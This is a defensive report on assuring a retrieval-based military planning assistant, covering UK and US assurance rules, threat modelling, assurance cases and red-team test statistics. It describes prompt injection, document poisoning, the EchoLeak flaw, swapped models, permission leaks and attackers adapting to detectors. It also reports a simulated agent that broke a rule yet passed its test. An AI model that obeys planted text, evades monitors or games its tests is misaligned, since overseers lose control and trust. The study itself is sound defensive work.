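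| An intruder has changed the stored report to 60 tonnes | The draft and the report agree | Comparison with a signed original |
| The search missed the summary that mentions drones | There is no citation to open | A list of required sources, or the planner's own knowledge |
| A restricted deception plan influenced the choice of road | The stated reasons and their citations are correct | The log of passages given to the model |

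A second planner, checking independently at the rates above, would cut the share of misquotations that get through from 73% to about 53% (0.73²). But with the forged report, both planners would open the same document and find the same false limit.

Review comes too late for some leaks, because a planner who reads a draft containing a passage from the deception plan has already seen it. An officer who checks a summary before it goes to an ally can stop an obvious leak, but may miss a harmless-looking detail that completes a secret the ally has partly worked out.

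Missing documents are the hardest problem to find by reading a draft, so the headquarters should give reviewers something to compare it with. For a river crossing, this could be a short list of required documents, including a current engineering survey, a threat report for each bank and the latest weather forecast. The planner could also write down the route, load limit and main threats they expect before opening the draft, as the cadets committed to an answer before seeing the advice. Reviewers could use the list to see that the draft had no threat report for the eastern bank, but not that it had used one report and missed a more recent one.

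The headquarters can test how well its planners review drafts by planting known errors in practice drafts and counting how many the planners find. The errors should include removed passages and forged sources as well as wrong figures, and the planners should work under the time pressure of an operation. If they found 45 of 50 misquotations but only 5 of 50 missing reports, the headquarters could count on review to catch misquotations but would need another safeguard against missing reports.

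## Assurance rules: what British and American defence require

Before planners can use the example headquarters' assistant, someone must decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. The British defence directive JSP 936 sets out what that evidence must include. In the United States, an official decides by granting or refusing an authority to operate. Two American proposals from 2025 would adapt security and assurance work to AI, but neither is binding.

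All of these cover many kinds of system besides assistants that search documents. How well they fit these assistants depends on what they require when the corpus changes after approval, when parts that work separately fail together, when the search has to respect each user's permissions, and when the supplier replaces the model.

### JSP 936, the British directive

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) applies to all defence projects that involve AI, including planning tools. In it, "must" marks compulsory actions and "should" marks recommended practice. Because it is departmental policy rather than an Act of Parliament, it binds ministry staff directly but suppliers mainly through their contracts.

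The directive's compulsory duties are less strict than they look. Its cover note calls the directive "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. An organisation that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how it will comply. A year later, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) described implementation of the ministry's responsible-AI policy as "at a formative stage".

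The public edition is version 1.1, from November 2024. The ministry must review the directive at least every two years, so a review is due in November 2026, but no revision seems to have appeared. The second part, which contains guidance and a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not public in 2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for project teams developed with the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl.

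A newer guide, the Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, fills some of the gap. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes the handbook's templates for "model cards", which record a model's purpose, performance and limits, and "system cards", which record the risks of the whole system and its surroundings. The system card matters more for a planning assistant, because a description of the model would not show a forged report or a missing access rule.

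The example headquarters is American-led, so JSP 936 would not govern it as a whole, but part of the policy would still apply to British planners posted there. When British forces use AI developed elsewhere, a senior British officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and the evidence must include a statement of ethical assurance. The Americans would therefore have to share some of their test results with the British, and those results might describe weaknesses in a SECRET system.

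### Who is responsible in Britain

Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). Seventeen bodies, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, had done so by October 2025. Each organisation's executive board must also send an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior officials.

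An individual project's ethical risk rating determines who can approve it. Critical risks go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers, while minor ones stay within the organisation. The rating uses residual risk, which JSP 936 defines as the risk that remains if the safeguards are working as intended. This gives a project team an incentive to be optimistic about its safeguards. If the team assumes that officers will catch most errors in the assistant's drafts, the rating falls and a more junior person can approve the system. The experiments on human review suggest that officers would miss many omissions, so the assumption needs its own evidence.

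A RAISO does not test or certify systems. *Laying the Groundwork* excludes "system-level assurance" from the role, which is about having the right processes and people in place. An annual statement could therefore be accurate even if the assistant's access filter did not work. Evidence about the filter has to come from the project team.

The ministry also lacks a complete central view of its AI use. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports, from a freedom of information reply, that individual staff are responsible for verifying AI-generated information. The reply concerns policy documents, so it is weak evidence about classified planning systems, which probably get closer attention.

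### What evidence JSP 936 asks for

The project team must define the AI's operational design domain, the directive's term for the conditions in which the team has shown that the AI performs acceptably. For the planning assistant, the domain might be questions about movement and supply, answered from typed English documents classified up to SECRET. Tests must cover the whole domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases, and must show that the AI behaves safely outside it. For example, if an ally sends a handwritten bridge survey in another language, the assistant should report that it cannot read the survey rather than guess the bridge's load limit.

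The security analysis must cover conventional attacks, misleading inputs and poisoning of the data used to develop the AI. The team must tell the risk owner about every known vulnerability that remains. The NCSC has argued that prompt injection may never be fully fixable, so the risk owner for a planning assistant would have to knowingly accept some of that risk.

The directive also allows an argument by comparison. Where AI replaces human work, as in the directive's example of planning vehicle routes, its supporters may be able to show that the AI is no riskier than the people who did the work before. To use this argument for the fuel convoy, the headquarters would need to know how often its planners chose a bad route without the assistant.

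The hardest duty to meet is JSP 936's requirement that the team assure and document the provenance of all data used to train and test the AI, including data from third parties. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) reports that suppliers train commercial language models on "huge, ill-defined data sets" and do not describe their contents well. A strict reading of the requirement would rule out most of the models a headquarters might want. Under the cover note, the team could instead record the missing provenance as a shortfall and plan how to reduce it, but that plan might never succeed because only the supplier can produce the records.

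### Authority to operate

US federal agencies generally secure their systems with the Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. For the planning assistant, they would work roughly as follows:

1. The headquarters assigns roles and decides how much risk it can tolerate.
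2. Staff categorise the system by how much harm a loss of secrecy, accuracy or availability would do.
3. They select security controls from a NIST catalogue, Special Publication 800-53.
4. Engineers put the controls in place.
5. Assessors check whether the controls work.
6. An authorising official reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.
7. Staff monitor the system and report changes.

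The authority to operate comes from step 6. A system without it should not run on the network, so it is a real barrier, unlike the two proposals from 2025. A review of the Army's command-and-control prototype found the missing access rules because someone examined user permissions across the whole system. A review limited to the cloud hosting would probably have missed them.

The Pentagon has been changing this process. In September 2025 it announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) and relies more on automation and continuous monitoring than on periodic paperwork. Continuous monitoring would suit an assistant whose corpus changes daily, but only if it covers the corpus. Software that tracks only server settings and missing patches would not detect a forged engineers' report.

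Congress then added duties specific to AI in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026. Section 1512 gave the defence secretary 180 days, until June 2026, to produce a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI. Section 1513 required a security framework for companies that develop or host AI for the department, which the department would then write into its contracts. Both sections leave the technical requirements to the department, so the act alone does not determine whether the assistant's search must filter by nationality. The headquarters must follow the resulting policy and contract terms.

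### The two American proposals

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to bring together the evidence about a system. Most of them worked in the Pentagon's AI office, and the others at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory. The Pentagon cleared the paper for publication, but the proposal is not binding.

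The framework has three phases: prepare for assurance, establish it and maintain it. It centres on the claim that a system used for its stated purpose will do what its users need and will not create "unacceptable risks" at any point in its life. Developers support the claim with a structured argument and evidence, and write an assurance plan for keeping the argument valid after the system enters service. Existing safety and cybersecurity reports can serve as evidence, so developers need not repeat every test.

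The framework requires a risk assessment but lets developers choose the method, and it leaves templates and worked examples to future work. Two headquarters could therefore both follow it even if one tested its assistant with forged documents and the other tested only whether answers matched the corpus.

*SAFE-AI*, by Kressel and colleagues at MITRE, is more detailed. It matches the attacks on AI systems listed in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue, to existing controls in the NIST catalogue. It also gives assessors interview questions and answers, because people trained on conventional systems may not know what to ask about a language model. According to its front page, it is not an official government position, but a control it recommends can become binding if the headquarters includes it in the security plan that the authorising official approves.

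### Four tests for the example assistant

| | JSP 936 | Authority to operate | Kapusta and colleagues | SAFE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes, within British defence | Yes, on US government networks | No | No |
| Corpus changes after approval | Covered on a literal reading | General change control and monitoring | Revalidation after events the developer chooses | "AI Data" means training and tuning data only |
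| Interaction of components | Teams must consider it | Depends on what the assessors examine | A main purpose of the framework | Controls assigned to four parts of the system |
| Permissions inside retrieval | No specific rule in the security section | General access controls | No specific rule among its main concepts | General access controls |
| Replacement of the model | Retesting of old and new behaviour | New assessment if officials judge the change significant | Revalidation | Left to the existing monitoring step |

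A forged report on the Orla bridge could enter the corpus days after the official approves the assistant. JSP 936 requires configuration management, meaning recorded and controlled changes, for all data "that influences the output of the AI", including descriptive data such as tags. That wording covers every document in the corpus. However, the requirement appears in a section on machine learning that lists only training, test and verification data, so a project team could argue that it does not apply to retrieved documents.

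On the literal reading, the team would have to record the origin and version of each imported document and be able to withdraw it. If several hundred documents arrived each day, the team could not repeat the full test programme for every import. A workable compromise would be to run a fixed set of questions each night and retest fully when a new kind of source appears. The forged report would still have a complete and orderly record, because configuration management tracks changes but does not check whether a document is true.

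*SAFE-AI* divides a system into its environment, platform, model and data, and requires each risk to be addressed in at least one of the four. It defines data as material used for training and tuning, so the corpus does not count as data. An assessor would probably treat it as part of the environment, which includes storage. Storage controls can prevent an intruder from editing the engineers' report, but a false report from an authorised ally needs different controls.

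**Interaction of components.** Kapusta and colleagues warn that separate reviewers can each approve a system and still miss a flaw that spans the areas they cover. In their example, penetration testers look for familiar software flaws but don't check whether slightly altered data can mislead the model. At the headquarters, one team might confirm that the search filter excludes the American-only convoy schedule, and another that the cache returns saved answers quickly. Neither would discover that the cache gives an allied officer an answer saved for an American planner.

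JSP 936 requires teams to consider emergent effects and cascading failures between systems. A team could meet this requirement with a paragraph of analysis, but tests of the whole chain, from imported document to displayed answer, would be stronger evidence and would expose the cache error.

Both JSP 936 and *SAFE-AI* deal carefully with secrets in a model's weights. JSP 936, the British directive, gives a model developed with classified data at least the same classification as that data, and requires the team to consider whether combining the data calls for a higher one. *SAFE-AI*, by Kressel and colleagues, likewise treats a model as sensitive if it changed after exposure to sensitive information. It adds that if a locally run model did not change, the exposure cannot directly cause a leak.

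That is true of the weights, but it could reassure a headquarters too much. Even if the planning assistant's weights never change, the deception plan can still reach the wrong planner through passages placed in the prompt. General access controls apply to the index as they do to any database. An assessor might be satisfied because only the assistant's software can open the index, even though that software reads every passage on behalf of every user.

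The headquarters should therefore write a specific requirement that no passage reaches the model unless the user may read it. To test this, staff could put a unique codeword in each of 40 restricted documents and search for them from 30 accounts with different tasks and nationalities, none of which may read any of them. That gives 1,200 checks. If the combinations were a random sample and none failed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about

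3 / 1,200 = 0.25%

A single wrongly marked document could still get through, because the test uses documents whose correct markings are already known.

JSP 936 has the clearest rules on replacing a model. After an update, the team must test both existing and new behaviour, so that a loss of accuracy on old tasks is not missed because results on new ones are good. Even a substantive change to the processors or operating system requires new evidence of satisfactory performance. Before a model is reused, the risk owner must have enough information about its assumptions and known weaknesses.

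Under an authority to operate, officials must decide whether a change is significant enough to require another assessment. If a supplier replaces the model without changing how the assistant's software connects to it, the replacement could look like a routine update. The headquarters can prevent this confusion by listing the language model, embedding model and standing instructions in its security plan as parts whose replacement always requires retesting.

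The supplier also has to cooperate. JSP 936 recommends contract terms on continuing support and access to models and data, but does not make them compulsory. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use. It notes that the directive requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate", which a contract would have to replace with something measurable. For the assistant, a contract could require 30 days' notice of any model change and a copy of the old version to use until testing is complete.

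### The dispute over speed

British ministers and commanders argue that delay is itself dangerous. The Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to staff from the department's leaders, warns that Britain will lose its operational advantage unless it adopts AI faster than its adversaries. They want the most capable models available "as soon as possible across all classifications", and planning is one of four priorities for a new taskforce. In the United States, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit has complained to Congress that commercial technology is held up waiting for an authority to operate.

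Slow approval also creates security risks, because a long review of every update would further delay security fixes on an isolated network. Planners who lack an approved tool may also be tempted to use an unapproved one. In *Laying the Groundwork*, the ministry recognises that a force can adopt a system while it is still unsafe or wait so long that it misses the benefit.

Critics reply that the evidence is falling behind. techUK (2026), a technology trade association whose members would benefit from faster purchases, nonetheless wrote that governance is evolving more slowly than the military use of AI. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) called for mandatory testing and more transparency, and warned that rapid investment without them could undermine security. Its examples mostly concern targeting and autonomous weapons, so they do not show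 how often a hastily approved planning assistant would fail.

The Army prototype is closer to the example. The memo on its security blamed haste, which supports the critics. But the Army says developers fixed many of the problems quickly, which supports officials who prefer to build early and correct mistakes as they find them. Whether that approach is acceptable depends on what data the system holds while developers are fixing it. A missing access rule does little harm if the system holds only exercise data, but if it holds real SECRET plans, an ally or an insider could read them, and fixing the rule later would not undo the disclosure.

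Some of the delay can be removed without reducing the evidence. Suppose a supplier releases a new model every six months and testing takes four. The headquarters then has the newest model for only two months out of six. If better tools cut the time for the same tests to one month, it would have the newest model for five. Kapusta and colleagues argue similarly, and expect clear and consistent requirements to account for most of the time their framework saves.

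The Ministry of Defence letter proposes to explore ways to rapidly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task" with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Faster evaluation would help most when a supplier replaces the model. It would provide much less evidence about a particular headquarters' permissions or the documents its allies send, because those are not part of the model.

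AI agents could also draft the descriptions of controls that an authorising official reads, which might save weeks of clerical work. But a security plan drafted this way might leave out a control, just as the models' briefs in *MA-Bench* left out required points. Assessors could check for omissions by comparing the draft with the full list of required controls. This is easier than finding a missing intelligence report because the list already exists. They would still have to test the controls, since a well-written description of an access filter is not evidence that the filter works.

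The UK Government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* says the taskforce will deploy AI responsibly and has exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls", which goes further than speeding up testing or paperwork. The announcement does not specify whether any part of JSP 936 is among the exemptions. That matters because skipping the retest after a change of model would leave planners relying on results from a model they no longer use, whereas skipping a spending approval would get a planning assistant to them sooner without changing how safe it is.

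## A complete assurance case for one planning assistant

The incidents and experiments relevant to a planning assistant differ in what the attacker needed and which part of the system failed. No single control would have prevented them all.

| Case | Attacker's access | Component that failed | Property lost or at risk | Main control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned mission rules, tested by Solanki and colleagues | Permission to add rules | Search | Accuracy | Detector fitted to the rule categories | Attackers who adapt to the detector |
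| EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot | An outside email address | Model, link handling, browser restrictions | Secrecy | Limits on what outside text can influence | The model may still obey planted text |
| Swapped models, tools and prompts, tested by Nguyen and Husain | Control of an agent's setup | The agent's configuration | Integrity | Comparison with approved versions | A server that falsifies the comparison |
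| Army command-and-control prototype | Any authorised account | User permissions, logs | Secrecy, accountability | Access filter before the search | Wrong markings, secrets deduced from permitted answers |
| CAE planning experiment | None | The user's attention | Awareness of threats | Required-source lists, practice with planted errors | Omissions that leave no trace in the draft |

EchoLeak was a flaw in a product companies were using, and the Army's reviewers examined a real prototype, but the other three cases are simulations. Their failure rates also measure different things, so a headquarters cannot rank the threats by comparing percentages.

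The attacker's access also affects how easily staff can detect an attack. Ward and Harguess (2025), in *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, point out that an outsider must complete several preparatory steps, such as studying the system, before poisoning its documents. An insider can skip these steps and may not know about the attack. At the example headquarters, a clerk who imports a manipulated allied annex poisons the assistant's documents unknowingly, and alarms for scanning or failed logins will not go off.

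### What the four threats leave out

Poisoning, tampering, injection and extraction all involve an attacker who wants a wrong answer or a secret. To look for other failures, engineers can use a method such as Microsoft's STRIDE. They draw a diagram of how data moves through the system and check each part against six types of threat. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapts the six threat types to AI systems.

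| STRIDE threat | Version for AI systems | Example at the headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A false server poses as the assistant and collects planners' questions |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | A forged report gives the Orla bridge a limit of 25 tonnes |
| Repudiation | Loss of provenance | Missing logs prevent investigators from tracing a wrong route |
| Information disclosure | Recovery of memorised training data | A planner extracts the deception plan from a fine-tuned model |
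| Denial of service | Exhaustion of computing resources | An enormous annex ties up the server on the night before the move |
| Elevation of privilege | Bypassing of safety rules | A planted instruction overrides the standing instructions |

Denial of service adds loss of service to the headquarters' list, and repudiation adds unreliable logs. A power cut or heavy use can cause loss of service even without an attacker. The loss becomes dangerous if planners have relied on the assistant for months and are out of practice at finding documents by hand.

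A log can fail because entries are deleted or because it records the wrong things. Each entry in Nguyen and Husain's system records the agent, the model, the time and the tool, but only a hash of the text the agent sent to the tool. An auditor who has the text can check it against the hash, and someone who steals the log learns little. But deleted text cannot be recovered from the hash, so the headquarters would also need to keep a protected copy of the text.

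STRIDE has no category for a model that misreads a table when no attacker is involved. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, found similar gaps when they applied three AI-specific methods to a company's system for turning customers' emails into market reports. All three methods covered poisoning and denial of service, and two covered prompt injection. None covered misinformation, supply-chain weaknesses or models with too much freedom to act. The study examined only one system and treated weaknesses in embeddings as not applicable, so it offers little evidence of how well the methods would examine an index. The headquarters should add model errors that no attacker caused, over-reliance by planners and compromised suppliers to the list by hand.

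Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz score each threat by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The scores help staff decide which threats to address first. But frequent overloads (5 × 3) and less frequent but more damaging forged reports (3 × 5) both score 15, and the scores don't show whether the controls are good enough.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers have written them for safety-critical systems for over fifty years, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025).

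A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "no passage reaches the model unless the user may read it". Evidence is a fact, such as the result of 1,200 searches for codewords hidden in restricted documents. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, every search goes through the same filter, so a filter that worked in the tests should also work for planners. Large claims rest on smaller ones, so the case forms a tree. Engineers often draw it as a diagram, but a table can hold the same information.

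A defeater is a reason a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. For example, a liaison officer retrieves a page of the deception plan. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, the 1,200 searches did not cover wrongly marked documents.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. A record of the wrong markings, based on some of these criteria, might contain:

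- **Source:** a security officer checked 200 randomly chosen documents and found three with markings that were too low.
- **Scope:** the permissions claim, for the whole corpus.
- **Response:** a second person now checks the markings on new imports.
- **Remaining risk:** at the same rate, about 300 of the 20,000 documents already in the corpus have markings that are too low.
- **Reopen when:** a new source joins the corpus, or a monthly check of 200 documents finds more than three errors.

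Gohar and colleagues tried their format on two case studies and have not yet tested it with users, so there is little evidence that it improves decisions.

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) adds a way to track progress by marking each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. It also separates guarantees that hold on every run from results on a named set of tests, statistical limits on risk, and plain description. The headquarters can use this distinction to avoid presenting a good test result as a guarantee.

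### A bounded claim for the example headquarters

Nobody could test a claim that the assistant is simply "secure". The headquarters could instead make this one:

> For the next six months, the 40 logistics and movement planners on the approved list can use version 3.2 of the assistant to answer questions and draft text about the brigade's move. It will run only the models and standing instructions in the signed inventory, and search only the movement corpus of typed English documents up to SECRET. No user will receive text from a passage they are not authorized to read. Fewer than one in 100 reviewed drafts will contain an error that could endanger the convoy or delay it by a day.

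The claim excludes choosing targets, interpreting the rules of engagement, issuing orders, planning other operations, and sending anything to allies without a release officer's approval. Some of these written rules also need to be backed by the system's design. For example, if the corpus contains no targeting documents, a planner who ignores the rule will get little help with targets.

The authorising official must decide whether one serious error in 100 drafts is acceptable. Eight smaller claims support the large one.

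| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| **Document origin:** every passage has a recorded author and, for key facts, a recorded observer | Staff trace a random sample of passages back to the originals | Someone changed the figures before the author signed |
| **Component integrity:** the server runs only approved parts | Signed inventory, attestation, a drill in which testers swap each part | The supplier delivered a model that already had a backdoor |
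| **Untrusted text:** planted instructions rarely change an answer | Attacks hidden in realistic orders and surveys, run on the exact model | Attackers adapt their text to the defence |
| **Permissions:** no passage reaches the model unless the user may read it | Codeword searches from many accounts, including tests of saved answers | Import staff marked a document too low |
| **Answer quality:** drafts include the required facts and quote them correctly | Planners grade answers to past questions without knowing whether a person or the assistant wrote them | The new operation raises different questions |
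| **Human review:** planners catch most of the remaining errors | Known errors planted in practice drafts | Planners have less time during the operation |
| **Monitoring:** staff notice a serious failure within a day | Unannounced drills, with the log's length recorded on another system | The alarms cover the servers but not the documents |
| **Recovery:** staff can withdraw a bad document and everything based on it, and can plan without the assistant | Timed drills | A planner copied the bad figure by hand |

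Component integrity and permissions can come closest to a guarantee, because ordinary software enforces both.

Evidence about untrusted text is weaker and applies only to the model tested. In the experiment by Nguyen and Husain, two models resisted none of the prompt injections and another resisted 93%. The average was about half, which would have been a poor prediction for any of those three.

Graders of answer quality should check how the assistant reached an answer as well as whether the answer was right. Huang describes a simulated telephone-company agent that read that a customer's contract had ended, restored the line anyway and still passed the test. The test's own scoring marked 231 of 456 recorded runs as failures. After Huang added checks on rules and reasons and a warning monitor, at least one method had flagged 407 runs. Some of those flags may be false alarms, but the original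 scoring missed real violations. A planning assistant might recommend the right road because it misread the bridge limit, and then get the next question wrong.

Answer quality and human review have to meet the error limit together. Suppose that six in every 100 drafts contain one serious error before review: two with misquoted figures and four with missing facts. If planners catch 90% of the misquoted figures but only 10% of the omissions, the number of bad drafts left is

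2 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.9 = 3.8

This is nearly four times the limit. Better citation checking could not fix it, because the omissions alone account for 3.6. The headquarters would need either a way for planners to catch more than 80% of the omissions or a narrower claim that covered only searching, not drafting.

Monitoring can cover patterns that the software should not block. Nguyen and Husain's log flags any request that reads private data from two or more offices, but they chose not to block such requests because an honest task can look exactly the same. If a liaison officer asks about hospitals, bridging equipment and road closures, the headquarters could similarly flag those questions for a security officer to review.

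### One report that passes every check

Suppose allied engineers resurvey the Orla bridge and confirm its 40-tonne limit. A clerk in their ministry, who works for the enemy, changes the figure to 25 tonnes before the ministry signs the report. The report is genuine, in that the right ministry issued it through the normal route, but the figure is false.

| Stage | What the check confirms | What it leaves open |
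|---|---|---|
| Signed import | The ministry signed this file, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the file matches the engineers' measurements |
| Index | The stored passage matches the imported file | Whether the file is correct |
| Permission filter | The planner may read the report | Whether the planner should believe it |
| Attestation | The approved model and instructions are running | Whether the passages in the prompt are true |
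| Citation review | The draft quotes the report correctly | Whether the limit is really 25 tonnes |

The model correctly concludes that a 36-tonne tanker cannot cross, and drafts an order sending the convoy along the coastal road, where the enemy is waiting. The staff responsible for each component can truthfully report that it worked. Combining the components' reliability figures would not reveal the problem either, because the order would be wrong even if every component were 100% reliable.

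*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) explains how such gaps arise. It treats each control as a contract that guarantees certain properties of its outputs if its inputs meet certain assumptions. Controls combine safely only when the guarantees of earlier controls cover the assumptions of later ones. Here, the import check guarantees that the ministry sent the report, but the draft assumes the report is true.

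Information can also be lost between controls, for instance if the import record includes a note that nobody has confirmed the new limit but the splitting software doesn't copy the note into each passage.

Zheng and Yang's prototype checks the whole chain from the original authorisation to the final action. It stopped all 2,560 simulated attacks, while the best of the incomplete versions let 65.6% succeed. Zheng and Yang run a security company and designed the tests themselves. They present the results as a check of the design's logic, not an estimate of real attack rates. Their system would accept the ministry's report because it does not check whether a trusted source told the truth. It also controls actions such as payments and would not stop a bad recommendation.

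Attackers can also exploit several weaknesses in sequence, as *EchoLeak* (2025) describes for the Copilot flaw. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes more generally that current defences "rarely compose".

A better check of the ministry's file would not solve the problem, because a true report could be identical to a false one, as with the rumour about the bridge's piers. Huang proves that no checker can judge both correctly.

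The case therefore needs a further claim, which no single component can support, that someone has independently confirmed any load limit that determines the route. An engineer at the headquarters could telephone the surveyor without going through the ministry. The software could also stop the draft when two surveys disagree, as they do here, where the older one gives 40 tonnes. Staff could test the whole path by sending 20 manipulated reports through the normal import process on a copy of the system and counting how many wrong routes an officer signs.

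### What 300 clean tests are worth

Suppose that testers try 300 planted instructions and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The true rate could be much lower, but the tests cannot rule out a rate of nearly 1%. At 1% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

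1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05%, and testers would need about 5,840 trials without a success to support that figure.

If one of the 300 instructions succeeds, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. To restore the 1% limit, developers need to fix that fault and run 300 new tests rather than repeat the old ones, because they now know what the old ones contain.

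The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which they often are not. In their case study, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz cut the success rate of attacks on a test chatbot from 80% to 15% by cleaning retrieved text and putting markers around it. They ran 50 prompts three times each, so the 150 results came from only 50 different attacks. If there are n trials, with m runs of each attack, and the correlation between runs of the same attack is ρ, the effective number of trials is

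n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 30 attacks, ten runs of each and ρ = 0.5, 300 trials provide about as much information as 55 independent trials, and the upper limit after a clean result rises above 5%. Testers cannot estimate ρ from the results if every trial ends the same way. They should therefore use 300 different attacks where they can, though even those may be too similar if one person wrote them all.

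Adaptive attackers weaken the limit further because it applies only to attacks like those in the test. Suppose one unusual style of instruction makes up 0.5% of the attacks from which testers draw their sample, but works 90% of the time. The testers have about a 26% chance of seeing no success from that style in 300 trials, yet an attacker who discovers it can use it every time. The isolated network makes this discovery harder but not impossible.

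Staff can also underestimate how many planted instructions will get through if they combine the results of two controls that tend to miss the same ones. If a filter and a reviewer each miss 10% of planted instructions, and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% will get past both. But if subtle instructions are hard for both to detect, the reviewer might miss 80% of those that pass the filter, so 8% will get through.

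Agreement between checks can mislead in the same way. In Huang's study, the warning monitor and the test's scoring flagged 161 of the same runs, when 93 would be expected if the two were independent. But the monitor had learned from the test's labels, so Huang does not count the agreement as independent confirmation.

### Changes that reopen the case

Huang defines a deployed system by its model and settings, prompt, documents, tools, permissions and environment, which includes its users and their tasks. Changing any of these may change how the system behaves. After a routine import, running the fixed set of nightly questions is enough, but other changes should reopen specific claims in the assurance case.

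| Change | Claims to test again |
|---|---|
| New language model or settings | Component integrity, untrusted text, answer quality, human review |
| New embedding model or passage length | Component integrity, document origin, permissions, answer quality |
| New standing instructions or tools | Component integrity, untrusted text, permissions, answer quality |
| New source of documents | Document origin, untrusted text, permissions |
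| Users from another country | Permissions, human review, monitoring |
| Fewer planners or shorter deadlines | Human review, recovery |
| New operation or task | The whole case |
| Newly published attack | Every claim whose evidence did not include it |

Staff could easily overlook the effect of shorter deadlines because the software has not changed. If the time allowed for checking a draft falls from an hour to ten minutes, the earlier measurements of human review no longer apply.

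Some events should lead to suspension before anyone has finished investigating:

- **Stop the whole service** if a user receives restricted text, a running part does not match the signed inventory, or the log stops recording.
- **Withdraw one source** if its documents contain planted instructions or a false figure, and remove drafts based on it.
- **Turn off drafting but keep search** if planners no longer have time for review, or miss too many planted errors in practice drafts.

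The duty officer should be able to suspend the assistant at once, but only the authorising official should be able to restore it. Before restarting anything, staff should save the logs, the index and any cached answers, since a restart could erase evidence.

An enemy could also exploit these rules by planting an obvious forgery the night before the move, so that staff withdraw an important source. Partial suspension limits the damage, and planners can prepare by regularly completing a planning exercise without the assistant.

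### Objections to assurance cases

People who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they may gather only favourable evidence. Outside review does not always correct this. Yu and colleagues note that reviewers often know less about the system than its developers do, and that they may check the presentation of a very long case more than its argument. Gohar and colleagues warn that poor records of defeaters make it possible to game an audit.

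*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes one answer, eliminative argumentation, which builds confidence by removing doubts, called defeaters, one at a time. This gives authors a reason to look for problems, but they could still list only weak objections and answer them all. Counting the answers would not help, because a single unresolved doubt may invalidate the case. People outside the project should therefore write some of the defeaters, and the record should include any that the project team rejected, with its reasons.

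The amount of work is also a serious problem. Yu and colleagues cite estimates that an air traffic control case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. If every change of model required a case that long, a headquarters would probably stop updating the case. The narrow claim reduces the work, and the table of changes lets staff repeat only the affected tests. A low-risk assistant that searches public manuals would need a much shorter case.

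Language models may save some time in reviewing the assurance case. Yu and colleagues had four models review assurance cases and found that the models could identify some faults but sometimes invented problems or gave vague advice. The researchers concluded that human reviewers are still necessary. The headquarters should also use a reviewing model from a different supplier than the planning assistant's model, to reduce the chance of shared errors.

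The hardest objection is that no assurance case can show that every unknown attack will fail. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, argues that developers cannot list every possible failure of an AI agent in advance, so testing alone cannot provide enough assurance. The paper is about agents that act on the world, whereas the example assistant only answers and drafts, but the point about testing applies to both.

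The case can still cover controls that work even when nobody predicted the attack. If the assistant cannot issue orders, no planted text can make it issue one. If a restricted passage never enters the prompt, no new wording can get the model to include it in an answer. Independently confirming the bridge limit protects the convoy whether the false figure came from a forged report, an altered index or an honest mistake.

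If no such control exists, the headquarters should list the risk as unaddressed. It should not treat the lack of known attacks as evidence of safety. Huang takes the same approach to the 49 telephone-company runs that no method flagged. If an unaddressed risk could lead the convoy into an ambush, the authorising official can refuse the whole claim or approve the assistant only for searching documents.
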